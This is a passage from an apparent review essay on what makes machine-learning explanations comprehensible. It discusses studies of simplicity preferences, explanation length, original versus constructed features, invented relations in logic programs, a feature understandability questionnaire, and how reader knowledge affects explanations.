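There is also strong evidence that people like simple explanations, but much of it is about causes. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) had students diagnose an alien with purple spots and sore "minttels". One disease would explain both symptoms, while two others would explain one each. When students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% found the single disease the most satisfying explanation.

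Choosing the single disease could have been a sensible guess about probability, since catching two diseases is usually less likely than catching one. Lombrozo therefore told another 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms, while 250 and 220 had the other two. If those two are independent, about 250/750 × 220/750 × 750 = 73 aliens have both, so the pair is more likely. Even so, 61% chose the single disease. When the pair was ten times as likely, 39% still did. Overall, the students answered as if the simpler explanation had started out about four times as likely as the other.

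The preference was much weaker when people didn't have to work out the probability. When Lombrozo told some students that about 73 aliens had both diseases, only 17% of them chose the single disease. In another experiment, where students watched the test results of 75 aliens, their choice of explanation seemed to affect their memory. The single disease occurred in 7% of the aliens. In the version where the pair of diseases was twice as likely, students who had chosen the single disease later estimated its frequency at 19% on average, compared with 8% among the others.

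These results don't contradict the preference for long rules, because adding a cause to a diagnosis differs from adding a condition to a rule. A second disease is one more thing that must have happened and that the reader can't observe, so adding it makes the diagnosis less likely. Anyone can check a condition such as a mushroom's brown spore print, and adding it to a rule only limits the cases the rule covers.

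Even for causal explanations, the preference for simplicity depends on how the causes combine to produce the effects. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports an experiment with 544 adults. The preference was strongest when either one cause or two could explain two independent effects, as with the aliens. It was modest when two causes jointly produced one effect, and it reversed in a third arrangement. The arrangement with joint causes is the closest to a decision rule, where several conditions together lead to one output. Johnson, Valenti and Keil (2019), in *Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation*, give a reason why the preference can go either way. Simple explanations are usually more probable before one looks at the data, but complex ones often fit the data better.

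### Three features or six

Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, tested explanations that a company might give its customers. Their two studies had 216 and 960 respondents after they excluded people who failed attention checks. Each question described a decision, such as showing someone an advertisement or refusing a loan, and offered two explanations, one using three features and the other six.

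The explanations also differed in format and in how specific their features were, so Ramon and colleagues used a statistical model to separate these effects from the effect of length. The table shows how often, calculated from their estimates, an average respondent would choose an explanation with six features over one with three if the two were otherwise alike.

| Decision | Share choosing six features |
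|---|---|
| Advertisement | 66% |
| Loan refused (first study) | 72% |
| Small loan approved | 68% |
| Mortgage approved | 67% |
| Mortgage refused | 64% |
| Small loan refused | 52% (not significant) |

This goes against the advice to give one to three reasons. But Ramon and colleagues tested only two lengths and expect the preference to reverse when there are too many features, so the result doesn't show that more is always better. Respondents also answered on behalf of an imaginary customer. Someone whose own mortgage application has failed might want every reason, or only the one they can act on.

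The other two influences were also strong in some settings. Respondents preferred specific features in explanations of loans but general ones in explanations of advertisements. For example, they preferred "sports websites" to the name of a basketball site in an advertisement's explanation. They disliked counterfactual explanations, which state what would have changed the outcome, for approved loans but not for refused ones. This makes sense, because an approved customer has no need to know what would have led to a refusal.

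### The whole truth about a playlist

A preference for longer explanations would be more reassuring if readers also learned more from them. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (2013), Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues measured both what people learned from explanations and what they thought of them. They built a program that recommended songs and explained it on paper to 17 people with no background in computer science. The explanations varied in soundness (how true each part is) and completeness (how much of the system they describe), which are both aspects of fidelity.

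The program found listeners with similar tastes and picked songs with a set of 100 decision trees. The soundest explanations showed a sample of these trees, while less sound ones showed a single tree or a tree with only one decision point. The most complete explanations listed 15 similar listeners instead of five, and included the program's level of certainty and a diagram of the whole process.

Participants listened to up to eight songs and said why they thought the program had chosen each one. Kulesza and colleagues scored their understanding by subtracting incorrect statements from correct ones. People with the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the four highest scores, and only they correctly described how the program selected songs. Most people with a medium version scored near the bottom. The researchers had expected the medium version to work best and the fullest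 explanations to overwhelm people.

People also felt more complete explanations were more worth the effort of reading. The one-question tree was the simplest to read, but people found it more mentally demanding and lost trust in the explanations. Kulesza and colleagues compare this tree to the brief reasons commercial services give, such as recommending a film because of its genre.

The study had 17 people in four groups, so one or two unusual participants could have changed the result. The scoring may also have favoured the fuller explanations, since people who read more facts about the program had more correct things to say. But the study at least shows that a longer explanation can help people understand a system when the added material answers a question they have, such as where the songs came from.

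### Accepting a rule without being able to use it

People can also prefer the explanation that serves them less well. *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* tested explanations of a model's training data. Participants preferred summaries because they found them comfortable, but the paper warns that being easy to use doesn't make an explanation adequate. People who could open further details step by step took in considerably more than those who read summaries, and reported about as much mental effort. When all the details appeared at once, people did not consistently criticise the data better than with a summary.

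Preferences therefore don't show whether short or long explanations are more comprehensible. Fürnkranz and colleagues didn't ask participants to classify a mushroom, and Ramon and colleagues didn't ask respondents to predict the next loan decision, so their results are about plausibility. Plausibility still matters, because a doctor who finds an explanation unconvincing may ignore a correct diagnosis, even if the explanation is easy to apply.

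The experiment on "and" suggests that some people prefer a rule because they have misunderstood it. One of its rules assigns the highest quality of living to places that are in the European Union and were once free imperial cities. Hamburg meets both conditions, but Madrid meets only the first. A reader who takes "and" to mean "or" would also apply the rule to Madrid, and may find the rule convincing because it seems to cover so many cities. In a forward simulation test, that reader would give the wrong answer for Madrid.

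## Are original features easier to understand than constructed ones?

Counts of rules and conditions treat every feature as a single item, however long its definition is. To make up for this, researchers use the third proxy, which favours features in their original recorded form over constructed ones. They reason that an explanation can name a constructed feature without showing its definition, so a one-line explanation may depend on a much longer formula.

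### What a constructed feature hides

*The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from a dataset about Roosevelt National Forest in Colorado. The model predicts what kind of forest covers each 30-by-30-metre patch of land. One patch has an elevation of 3,179 metres. Many learning algorithms work better when all features have a similar range, so developers often standardise each feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. The patch's standardised elevation is 0.784.

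A rule such as "standardised elevation above 0.5" has only one condition, but few readers could say which patches it covers. Readers can work out the cutoff in metres from the published values for two patches, which differ by 56 metres in elevation and by 0.2 in standardised elevation. One standard deviation is therefore 280 metres. One of the patches, at 3,123 metres, has a standardised elevation of 0.584, so the average is about 2,960 metres and the rule covers patches above about 3,100 metres. Standardising loses no information, so a program could print the elevation in metres instead.

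A principal component is harder to interpret. It is a weighted sum of several features, with weights chosen to preserve as much of the variation in the data as a single number can. The same two patches lie at similar heights in the same wilderness area, but the first principal component is −1.965 for one and 2.278 for the other. A reader can't tell from these numbers how the patches differ. Even a reader who knows the weights can't recover the original values, because many different patches have the same sum. Checking a condition on a component of six features would take six multiplications and five additions.

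Body mass index (BMI) is also a constructed feature, calculated as weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The formula is no simpler than the one for standardising. Yet BMI is so familiar that many people who couldn't write down its formula know that a BMI of 22 is normal and that 30 counts as obese.

Using only original features would also make some explanations much longer. "BMI of at least 30" is one condition. The equivalent weight is about 77 kilograms for someone 1.60 metres tall, 92 kilograms at 1.75 metres and 108 kilograms at 1.90 metres, so ordinary rules need a separate weight limit for each height. Covering heights from 1.50 to 2.00 metres in steps of one centimetre takes 51 rules. An explanation can therefore score better for using original features but far worse on the number of rules.

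Whether a feature is original also depends on what the dataset records. If a clinic records only BMI, BMI is an original feature of the clinic's data. Credit scores are likewise original features in the data of a lender who buys them from an agency, although the agency calculated each score from a long credit history with a formula the lender may never see.

### Five projects with real users

Zytek and colleagues worked on machine-learning systems in five fields, with experts in each who did not know machine learning. Confusion about the features was a major obstacle in every project, but the experts did not all want the same kind of feature.

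In the first project, social workers decided which reports of possible child abuse to investigate, with the help of a risk score from 1 to 20. The model was a weighted sum of over 400 features, which people had chosen by hand and described in plain language. Most of the social workers' confusion and distrust came from these features, rather than from the model or the type of explanation, even though the features and model should have been easy to understand by the usual standards. Some of the wording was awkward, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". Other features were clear but seemed irrelevant, such as whether the family received food aid. One expert saw that missing birth dates for two parents lowered the risk score, and couldn't imagine how that would protect a child.

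In the second project, security analysts looked for malware that contacts its attacker through constantly changing domain names. The malware generates a long list of names and tries them all, but the attacker registers only one. The model's features summarised each computer's activity, for example by the number of failed lookups or the randomness of the names. The analysts found the raw logs more useful because they had to investigate the specific names a suspicious computer had looked up.

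Six clinicians, with an average of 17.5 years' experience, had a similar complaint about a model that predicted complications after heart surgery. They found its averaged features, such as a patient's mean heart rate, harder to interpret than the original signal. This makes sense because a mean of 80 beats a minute could come from a steady pulse or from one that swung between 50 and 110.

The fourth project suggests the opposite. Online courses record data such as how many hours of video a student has watched and how often the student has attempted the homework. Instructors and course designers got the most use out of abstract summaries of these data, such as "participation", which combines video hours with homework attempts. They also needed to know where the summaries came from.

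In the fifth project, six experts monitored signals from satellites. Software had filled gaps in the data with estimates, and users were confused by charts that did not distinguish these estimates from real measurements. So an original feature can include some constructed values.

These are reports of experience. Nobody ran an experiment that gave half of the clinicians averages and the other half signals, then compared their mistakes. The users' tasks may explain some of the disagreement. An analyst or a surgeon has to act on the details of one case, while an instructor may want an overview of a whole class.

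Little other research helps settle the question. Zytek and colleagues searched 19 leading conferences and journals and found 106 machine learning papers that mention interpretable features. Of these, 47 did not elaborate on the idea, and only one tested people to measure how interpretable features were.

### Properties that matter to readers

Zytek and colleagues propose to replace the single label "interpretable" with more specific properties. Some of these matter only to the model's developers, such as whether the software accepts the feature's format. The following matter to readers:

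| Property | A feature has it if | Example of a feature without it |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | the reader knows the words and codes in its name | "x12" |
| Human-worded | its description is the one most natural to the reader | "gender is male: TRUE" |
| Understandable | it refers to something real that the reader can reason about | the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | the reader has reason to think it is related to the outcome | a car's colour, for predicting its top speed |
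| Abstract concept | it combines several inputs into an idea that the reader uses | a car's horsepower |
| Trackable | the reader can trace it to the raw data | a car's "quality", with no list of what went into it |
| Simulatable | the reader can recalculate it from the raw data | "test grade over time" |

(A reader can trace "test grade over time" to the grades, but it could mean the slope of a trend line or the gap between the latest grade and the average.)

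An original feature is guaranteed only to be trackable and simulatable, because there is nothing to calculate, and it loses even these properties if somebody has filled in missing values without marking them. A buyer would not expect a car's colour, an original feature, to affect its top speed, but would find a constructed "quality" score both understandable and meaningful. BMI, also a constructed feature, has all seven properties for a reader who knows the formula and most of them for one who doesn't.

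The properties an explanation needs depend on its users. Zytek and colleagues recommend meaningful, understandable and human-worded features for the child-welfare screeners, who trusted their own judgement and mainly wanted to use the model to find things they had missed. They recommend simulatable features for the clinicians, who were used to seeing all of a patient's data.

### Translating features for the reader

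Developers usually transform features to suit the model. Zytek and colleagues argue that explanations need transformations to suit the reader, and illustrate several with the forest data:

| Before | After | Transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Standardised elevation of 0.784 | 3,179 m | Reverse the scaling |
| Four yes-or-no features, one per wilderness area | "Comanche Peak" | Restore the category |
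| Elevation between 2,525 and 3,192 m | "Subalpine" | Use ranges with a real-world meaning |
| 450 m horizontally and 56 m vertically from water | 453 m from water | Combine related numbers |
| A particular soil type | One of eight geological zones | Use a broader category |
| Illumination of 156, 231 and 211 at three times of day | "High" light level | Build an abstract concept |

The first two transformations recover an original feature. The other four produce new constructed features, so a more readable explanation can be further from the recorded data. Zytek and colleagues also suggest flagging estimated values and showing raw data next to the features calculated from it. *Pyreal* (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes software that converts data and explanations between the features a model uses and the ones people want to see, and reports that it produced more useful explanations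 than existing systems did.

Such conversions can reduce an explanation's fidelity. Reversing the scaling is safe because every standardised value corresponds to exactly one elevation, but grouping values into ranges loses information. The patches at 3,179 and 3,123 metres are both subalpine, so if the model has a threshold at 3,150 metres, an explanation in terms of zones cannot show why it treats them differently.

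A developer could also use a constructed feature to mislead. Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a higher risk of reoffending for black people. If the developer merges race into a broad concept called "socioeconomic factors", readers of the explanation can't see what race contributes. An auditor looking for discrimination therefore has good reason to insist on seeing the features the model uses, even if a summary would serve a caseworker better.

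### Grouping thousands of features

An explanation in terms of the original features may be nearly useless when a model has tens of thousands of them. *Metafeatures-Based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data* (Ramon, Martens and colleagues, 2021) studies models that make predictions from what people do online or from the words in a text. Such a model might have a yes-or-no feature for every Facebook page that a person could like. Each feature is easy to read, but most people have liked only a tiny fraction of all pages, so a rule about one page covers very few people. The rule can also be baffling, because a feature that people understand may still not be meaningful to most of them. In earlier research that the paper cites, for example, liking the page "Curly Fries" was among the best predictors of high intelligence.

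Ramon and colleagues therefore combined the features into groups, which they call metafeatures. Experts can define the groups by hand, for instance by putting all pages about machine learning together, or an algorithm can group features with similar patterns of use. Each page belongs to one group, and a person's value for a group is the share of their likes in that group. Someone with 170 likes, 17 of them in one group, has a value of 0.1 for that group. The original model still uses the individual pages, while a decision tree with a depth of at most five uses the groups to imitate the model's outputs.

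On eight of nine datasets, trees that used the automatic groups had higher fidelity than trees that used the original features. The average gain across all nine was 6 percentage points, but two datasets account for over two-thirds of it. Fidelity rose from 63% to 84% for a model that predicts how many comments a photo will get, and from 77% to 95% for one that predicts the gender of users on a dating site. The average gain on the other seven datasets was 2.4 points.

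Hand-made groups were available for two datasets, and the automatic groups did better on both:

| Features in the tree | Fidelity, Facebook likes | Fidelity, film viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Original features | 75.1% | 75.5% |
| Hand-made groups | 77.7% | 71.5% |
| Automatic groups | 81.7% | 78.9% |

The groups that a reader would most easily recognise did not produce the best imitation, and for films they did worse than using no groups. An automatic group has no name until an analyst looks at its most important members and chooses one. The Facebook data had 5,357 pages in 70 automatic groups, or about 77 pages per group. A rule with one condition on such a group looks as short as a rule about one page, but the group's full definition is a list of pages that may have no obvious common theme.

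Ramon and colleagues did not test any of the trees on people. They assumed that the automatic groups would make sense to readers and that the hand-made ones were comprehensible by design. The child-welfare project is a reason to doubt the second assumption, because its features were also made by people and still confused the screeners.

### Invented relations, with and without names

Schmid, Zeller and colleagues tested constructed terms on people in *How does Predicate Invention affect Human Comprehensibility?*, using logic programs about family relations. Muggleton and colleagues later republished the experiment together with a second one. A learning system can invent a new relation to make its rules shorter. Defining a great-grandparent using only "father" and "mother" takes eight rules of three conditions each, one rule for each possible line of descent. Three rules with five conditions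 in total are enough if the system invents a relation p1, which holds between X and Y if X is the father or mother of Y.

The participants were 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in logic programming. They studied definitions of "grandfather", "grandparent", "great-grandparent" and "ancestor", all under the meaningless name "p", and answered seven questions about each. Some students saw definitions based on "father" and "mother" with an ordinary family tree. Others saw "q1" and "q2" in place of "father" and "mother", and letter codes in place of people's names. For every student, two of the four definitions included the invented relation "p1".

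Average scores were higher with familiar names for all four relations. The difference was significant only for "grandfather" (an estimated 1.55 points out of seven, p = 0.03), though "great-grandparent" came close (1.12 points, p = 0.07). The invented relation made no consistent difference. It may have helped with "great-grandparent" when the other names were also meaningless and nobody had asked the students to think of a name first (1.6 points, p = 0.09). So familiar words probably improved accuracy, but reducing a definition from 24 conditions to five had no clear effect.

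The figure for "grandfather" needs some caution because the material appears to contain a mistake. In the printed version with p1, X is the father or mother of Z, and Z is the father of Y. This describes a grandparent on the father's side, which includes grandmothers and leaves out the mother's father. If the students saw it in this form, about half of them answered questions about a different relation. That could also be why only 28 students named this relation correctly, compared with 50 for "grandparent".

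Students who worked out what "p" stood for did much better on the questions. For "ancestor", students who named the relation correctly averaged 5.8 points, compared with 3.1 for those who named it incorrectly. Schmid and colleagues had predicted this on the theory that people understand an unfamiliar term by matching it to something they already know. But Muggleton and colleagues point out that solving the questions may also help people recognise the relation. Asking students to name the relation before they answered did not generally improve their scores, which is some evidence against the theory.

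The experiment also didn't test constructed terms whose names already mean something to the reader, such as BMI. The invented relation was always called "p1" rather than the obvious "parent", even when the rest of the definition used familiar words. In the decision sets about aliens, the named concepts that slowed people down also had arbitrary names, so that experiment didn't test meaningful names either.

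Rules can help people even when the names in them are unfamiliar. In their second experiment, Muggleton and colleagues disguised the "grandparent" problem as fictitious chemistry. They asked 22 students to find the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 then answered an average of 1.8 out of seven questions correctly. After they saw four rules that a machine-learning system had found, their average rose to 5.2. Another 21 students, who got the rules without trying to find them first, averaged 4.3. All of these students had a good background in logic, so the result may not extend to people who have never seen a formal rule.

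### Asking people which features they understand

If being original says little about whether people understand a feature, developers can ask them. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, designed a questionnaire for this purpose. People read statements about a feature and respond on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). There are eight statements for numerical features and nine for categorical ones, such as a type of degree. The statements measure two factors:

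- **Understanding and measurement** has five statements for numerical features, including "I know what this feature measures" and one about telling high values from low ones. Categorical features have six, including "I require no support to understand the feature."
- **Feature-outcome relation** has the same three statements for both types. They concern whether the feature should be used to predict the outcome, whether it is important for the outcome, and whether its influence is fair.

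Rossberg and colleagues revised their draft questionnaire with six experts, five laypeople in two focus groups, and 89 pilot participants. Then 1,440 people each rated three of nine features from hiring, medicine and lending. The team used half of the answers to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike, and the other half to check that the same groups reappeared. A model with a single factor fitted the answers much worse.

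None of the statements is about whether a feature is original. At least three of the study's five numerical features (BMI, credit score and personality score) are calculated, but a participant can still give them full marks if the features are familiar and seem relevant.

The second factor is closer to plausibility than to comprehensibility. Someone may know what a postcode is and still object to its use in lending decisions. If they answer 5 to the first five statements and 1 to the last three, the postcode averages 3.5, the same as a feature that they only half understand but mildly approve of. The correlation between the factors was 0.53 for numerical features and 0.66 for categorical ones, so a single average can hide a difference between them. Rossberg and colleagues rejected a focus group's suggestion to ask about fairness because they considered it unrelated to understanding, but the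 final questionnaire includes a statement about it.

The other limitation, which they acknowledge, is that the scale measures what people believe they understand. Someone can be sure they know what total cholesterol measures and be wrong. The only user study found in Zytek's literature search, by Yadav and colleagues, was more demanding. It gave 35 people the definition and formula of each feature and had them calculate its value for new data. But this only tests whether people can follow the formula, and a person can correctly calculate a BMI of 31 without knowing whether that is high. A better check on the questionnaire would be to show people some values and ask which are unusually high or low.

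### Choosing features by their ratings

In October 2026, the same team published a test of whether these ratings can improve explanations. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, used two public datasets. One has 19 features of 7,043 telecoms customers, and the model predicts who will switch to another provider. The other has 24 features of 55,692 medical patients, and the model predicts who smokes. The procedure had five steps:

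1. About 30 people rated each feature with the questionnaire.
2. An algorithm ranked the features by how much they helped the prediction. The researchers kept those above the point where importance levelled off, which left nine telecoms features and eight medical ones.
3. From these, they chose the five features with the highest ratings. For comparison, they also made a set of the five most important features, whatever their ratings.
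4. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on each set.
5. For ten cases from each dataset, they calculated feature attributions and turned them into short texts. One text predicts that a customer will leave because of a month-to-month contract, a fibre-optic connection, a lack of technical support and above-average monthly charges.

Choosing better-understood features made almost no difference to accuracy. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of correct predictions in each of the two classes.

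| Dataset | Choice of features | Average rating | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecoms | Highest ratings | 4.16 | 75.25% |
| Telecoms | Most important | 3.96 | 75.35% |
| Medical | Highest ratings | 3.79 | 75.54% |
| Medical | Most important | 3.54 | 75.40% |

One reason may be that features overlap. The telecoms set with the highest ratings leaves out "tenure", the number of months a customer has stayed, but includes monthly and total charges. The customer in the example pays 96.05 a month and has paid 1,740.70 in total, which implies a tenure of about 18 months. For the medical data, limiting the model to five features seems to have reduced accuracy far more than favouring the well-understood ones did. A random forest with all 24 features averaged 83.1% accuracy, even without tuning.

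Sixty people saw pairs of texts explaining the same case and chose the one they understood better. They chose the text with the better-understood features in 185 of 300 telecoms comparisons and 200 of 300 medical ones. After accounting for differences between participants, Rossberg and colleagues estimate the probability of this choice at 64.5% for telecoms and 71.6% for the medical data, both significantly above 50%.

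Another 59 people rated each text by itself on ten statements, for a total between 10 and 50 points. Texts using the better-understood features scored only 1.03 points higher for telecoms (p = 0.17) and 0.08 points higher for the medical data (p = 0.85), and neither difference was significant. Rossberg and colleagues suggest that the sample may have been too small, and note that nobody has validated this rating scale. Sample size does not convincingly explain the medical result, because the 95% confidence interval rules out an advantage of more than about one point, even though the side-by-side preference was stronger in the medical data. It seems people can prefer one text when they see two side by side and still consider both about equally good.

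Neither part of the experiment tested comprehension, since nobody had to predict an output or say what would change it. Rossberg and colleagues propose measuring objective comprehension next. One group of people said they understood certain features better, and a second group then said the same about texts containing those features. It is useful to know that the first group's ratings carried over to whole explanations, but both groups may simply have favoured familiar words.

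Some original features seem harder to understand than others, and the proxy does not capture this. If features had been selected on importance alone, the medical model would have used serum creatinine, the blood level of a waste product that the kidneys remove, and Gtp, a liver enzyme. The selection procedure replaced them with age and weight. All four are original features, taken directly from the dataset. Even "hearing (right)", which looks simple, got a low rating, possibly because people did not understand its units. Both medical explanations use only original features, so the proxy gives them the same score, yet people chose one over the other about 70% of the time.

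## How much depends on what the reader already knows?

Most people have never had to interpret a serum creatinine value, but a kidney specialist does it every day and would presumably rate the feature as much easier to understand. The same explanation could therefore be clear to one reader and obscure to another. This suggests the stronger claim that the reader's background knowledge matters more than an explanation's length, its number of rules or the origin of its features.

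### Labour contracts and contact lenses

Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), in *User-oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability*, compared a familiar subject with an unfamiliar one. They showed 100 students pairs of models and asked which was easier to understand. The models were decision trees and rules produced by six learning algorithms. Models for one dataset predicted whether a labour contract was acceptable, based on facts such as the pay rise and the number of holidays. Models for the other predicted whether a patient should get hard contact lenses, soft ones or none, based on age, prescription, astigmatism and tear production.

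Allahyari and Lavesson expected the students to know a lot about work contracts and little about fitting lenses. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that the students found larger models easier to understand for contracts and smaller ones easier for lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson suggest that this is because complex models are hard to follow without prior knowledge, while in a familiar subject the extra steps and features may add to the reader's understanding.

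Piltaver and colleagues suggest another reason, which is that the trees in the study were simple and probably seemed less comprehensible because they disagreed with what the students knew. For example, a tree that judges a contract only by its pay rise and holidays ignores the pension and health insurance, which anyone who has had a job might expect it to consider. The physicians who rejected short rules in Kononenko's work had a similar complaint. Gamberger and Lavrač (2003) addressed this complaint by adding "supporting factors" to short medical rules. The rule doesn't need these features, but their values differ greatly between patients with and without the disease. Fürnkranz and colleagues report that medical experts found the rules more plausible with these additions.

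In both accounts, knowledge reverses the effect of size, but the experiment is weak evidence for this. Allahyari and Lavesson estimated the students' knowledge from the subject matter and did not test it. The datasets also differ in other ways: the contract data have 16 features and two possible outputs, while the lens data have four features and three outputs, so a "large" model is not the same thing in each. With only two datasets, any of these differences could have caused the reversal. The students also only said which models they preferred, and nobody checked whether they could apply them.

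Other experiments leave the role of knowledge even less clear. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* says in its abstract that comprehensibility depends on many factors outside the model. But Fürnkranz and colleagues point out that the study doesn't report what its participants knew about the subject, so they can't rule out that participants were less accurate with larger models only because they lacked that knowledge.

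### Conditions that point the wrong way

Three years before Michael Pazzani objected that nobody had shown smaller models to be more comprehensible, he had compared size with agreement with medical knowledge. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, used data on people with and without early signs of dementia. The features were age, sex, years of education, and the answers to two common screening tests, in which patients have to give the date, say the months backwards and remember an address. A learning program called FOCL produced decision lists such as this one:

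1. If the patient has more than five years of education, doesn't know the date and doesn't know the name of a nearby street, the patient is normal.
2. Otherwise, if the patient needed more than two repetitions to learn the address and is over 86, the patient is normal.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than nine years of education and made fewer than two mistakes recalling the address, the patient is normal.
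4. Otherwise, the patient is impaired.

Four of the seven conditions treat a bad sign as a good one. FOCL picks such conditions partly because it builds a rule one condition at a time, so few patients are left by the end of the rule and a meaningless pattern can look informative by chance.

Pazzani and his co-authors then added monotonicity constraints. For each feature, the user states whether a higher value makes impairment more or less likely, and FOCL ignores any condition that contradicts this. The constraints had almost no effect on accuracy (90.7% with them, 90.6% without) or on the average length of a list (4.30 conditions with them, 4.65 without). Without the constraints, an average of 2.13 conditions per list contradicted them. Even when the team reversed every constraint, accuracy only fell to 88.1%. Many different lists fit such data almost equally well, so a developer can choose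 among them for the reader's benefit with little loss of accuracy.

Two neurologists read 16 lists of each kind in random order and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each one when screening patients.

| | Neurologist 1 | Neurologist 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Correlation of rating with wrong-way conditions | 0.433 | 0.623 |
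| Correlation of rating with number of conditions | 0.208 | 0.020 |
| Correlation of rating with number of rules | 0.278 | 0.011 |

(The paper prints the correlations without signs.)

The squared correlation is the share of the variation in ratings that a factor can account for. Wrong-way conditions can account for 19% of the variation in the first neurologist's ratings and 39% in the second's, while the number of conditions can account for 4% and almost none. Pazzani and colleagues write that the number of conditions did affect the first neurologist's judgment, though less than wrong-way conditions did. But with 32 lists, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so the figures for the number of conditions could easily be due to chance.

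The comparison was not a fair test of size, however. FOCL had shortened all the lists, and the two kinds differed by less than 10% in average size, so size varied too little to correlate strongly with anything. Before shortening, the unconstrained lists averaged 18.63 conditions, of which 12.13 pointed the wrong way. If the neurologists had also read those lists, size would probably have mattered more, but its effect would have been hard to separate from that of the wrong-way conditions. Shortening removed about ten of the twelve wrong-way conditions, so a low number of conditions may partly indicate agreement with prior knowledge.

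The first neurologist had worked on the project for about a year and knew its aim. The second had no connection with it, so the same pattern is more convincing in the second neurologist's ratings. But that neurologist gave even the constrained lists an average of only 2.38 out of 10. One possible reason appears in the printed example of a constrained list, where one rule classifies everyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, however many questions they got wrong. The rule fits the association between education and lower risk, but few neurologists would screen patients like this.

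In their 2001 paper *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts*, Pazzani's group added a second medical problem, the risk of intellectual disability. Rules learned with the constraints were again at least as accurate as those learned without them, and experts were on average more willing to use the constrained rules.

Both papers measured acceptance, which reflects how plausible an explanation seems rather than how comprehensible it is. A neurologist can reject the first dementia list because they understand it perfectly.

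### A score for agreement with knowledge

Martens, Vanthienen and colleagues (2011), in *Performance of Classification Models from a User Perspective*, proposed a way to measure how well a model agrees with prior knowledge, which they call justifiability. They treat it as a third standard for judging models, alongside accuracy and comprehensibility, and applied it to credit scoring and to predicting which customers will leave a company. They express prior knowledge as constraints. Some concern a single feature, such as the direction of its effect, and others concern several features, such as a preference for one group over another.

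As Fürnkranz and colleagues describe it, the score is essentially a weighted sum over the features. Each feature contributes the fraction of cases in which the model needs it to tell the outputs apart. A simplified version for the loan model is

justifiability = Σ w × a

where w is a feature's weight, with all weights adding up to 1. To find a, take the cases in which changing that feature alone would change the output, and calculate the share in which the change goes in the expected direction. In the original loan model, this share is 1 for all three features, so the score is 1.

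Suppose that the model instead favors applicants with an income *below* $40,000 and otherwise stays the same. Income affects the decision only for applicants with few missed payments and a high debt, and its effect there is always in the wrong direction, so its share is 0. With equal weights, the score falls to 0.67. If the weights reflect that missed payments matter in three times as many combinations of the other facts as income or debt does, the score is 0.80. The two loan models have the same number of rules and conditions and use the same original features, so all three proxies have the same values for both.

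A low score can be informative. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that had learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die. The pattern was real, because the hospital sent such patients straight to intensive care, but using the model to send them home would have been dangerous. An explanation method that preferred medically sensible conditions might have hidden the problem from doctors. Pazzani's constraints avoid hiding such problems because they change the model itself. Constraints on the explanation alone would reduce its fidelity.

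### One condition or 23 rules

Knowledge also affects how much readers must hold in memory to follow an explanation. In a classic 1973 study, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed a chess master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. The master correctly placed about 16 pieces, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three placed only a few correctly. The master recognised familiar groups, such as a castled king behind its pawns, and remembered each group as one unit, rather than having a better memory in general. The study tested only three players, but later studies confirmed the main result. They also found that strong players have a small advantage on random boards.

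Medical terms can work in the same way. Suppose that a hospital's model flags a patient, and that the explanation is "the patient meets the SIRS criteria". SIRS is the systemic inflammatory response syndrome, and a patient meets the criteria by passing at least two of these four tests:

- a temperature above 38 °C or below 36 °C
- a heart rate above 90 beats a minute
- more than 20 breaths a minute, or a carbon dioxide pressure below 32 mmHg in arterial blood
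- a white blood cell count above 12,000 or below 4,000 per cubic millimetre, or more than 10% immature cells

To a clinician who knows the term, this is one condition. A lay reader has to check four tests, with eight comparisons in total, and count how many tests are passed. Without the term, a list of rules that join conditions only by "and" needs a rule for every pair of comparisons from different tests. There are two, one, two and three ways to pass the four tests, so the list needs 2 + 4 + 6 + 2 + 3 + 6 = 23 rules, each with two conditions.

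One can build this difference into description length, the number of bits needed to write the explanation down. If E is the explanation and K is what the reader knows, then

L(E | K) = L(E) + Σ L(definition of t | K)

where the sum runs over every term t in the explanation that the reader doesn't know. If a definition contains other unknown terms, such as "immature cells", their definitions count too. Muggleton and colleagues' distinction between public and private terms is a simple version of this, in which K contains the terms that every member of a group knows.

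The code used earlier for the mushroom lists takes eight bits per condition and one per rule, so a rule whose only condition is "meets the SIRS criteria" takes nine bits. The definition takes 70 bits: eight for each of the eight comparisons, one after each test to show whether another follows, and two to state how many tests the patient must pass. The explanation is therefore 9 bits long for the clinician and 79 for the lay reader. The next table compares two slightly longer explanations, but only by length, because they cover different patients.

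| Explanation | Conditions | Clinician | Lay reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the SIRS criteria and is over 60 | 2 | 17 bits | 87 bits |
| Temperature above 38 °C, heart rate above 90, and over 60 | 3 | 25 bits | 25 bits |

The first is shorter for the clinician and the second is shorter for the lay reader, so no count based on the text alone can rank them correctly for both. This difference between readers matters less when a model uses the term many times, because the lay reader needs only one definition.

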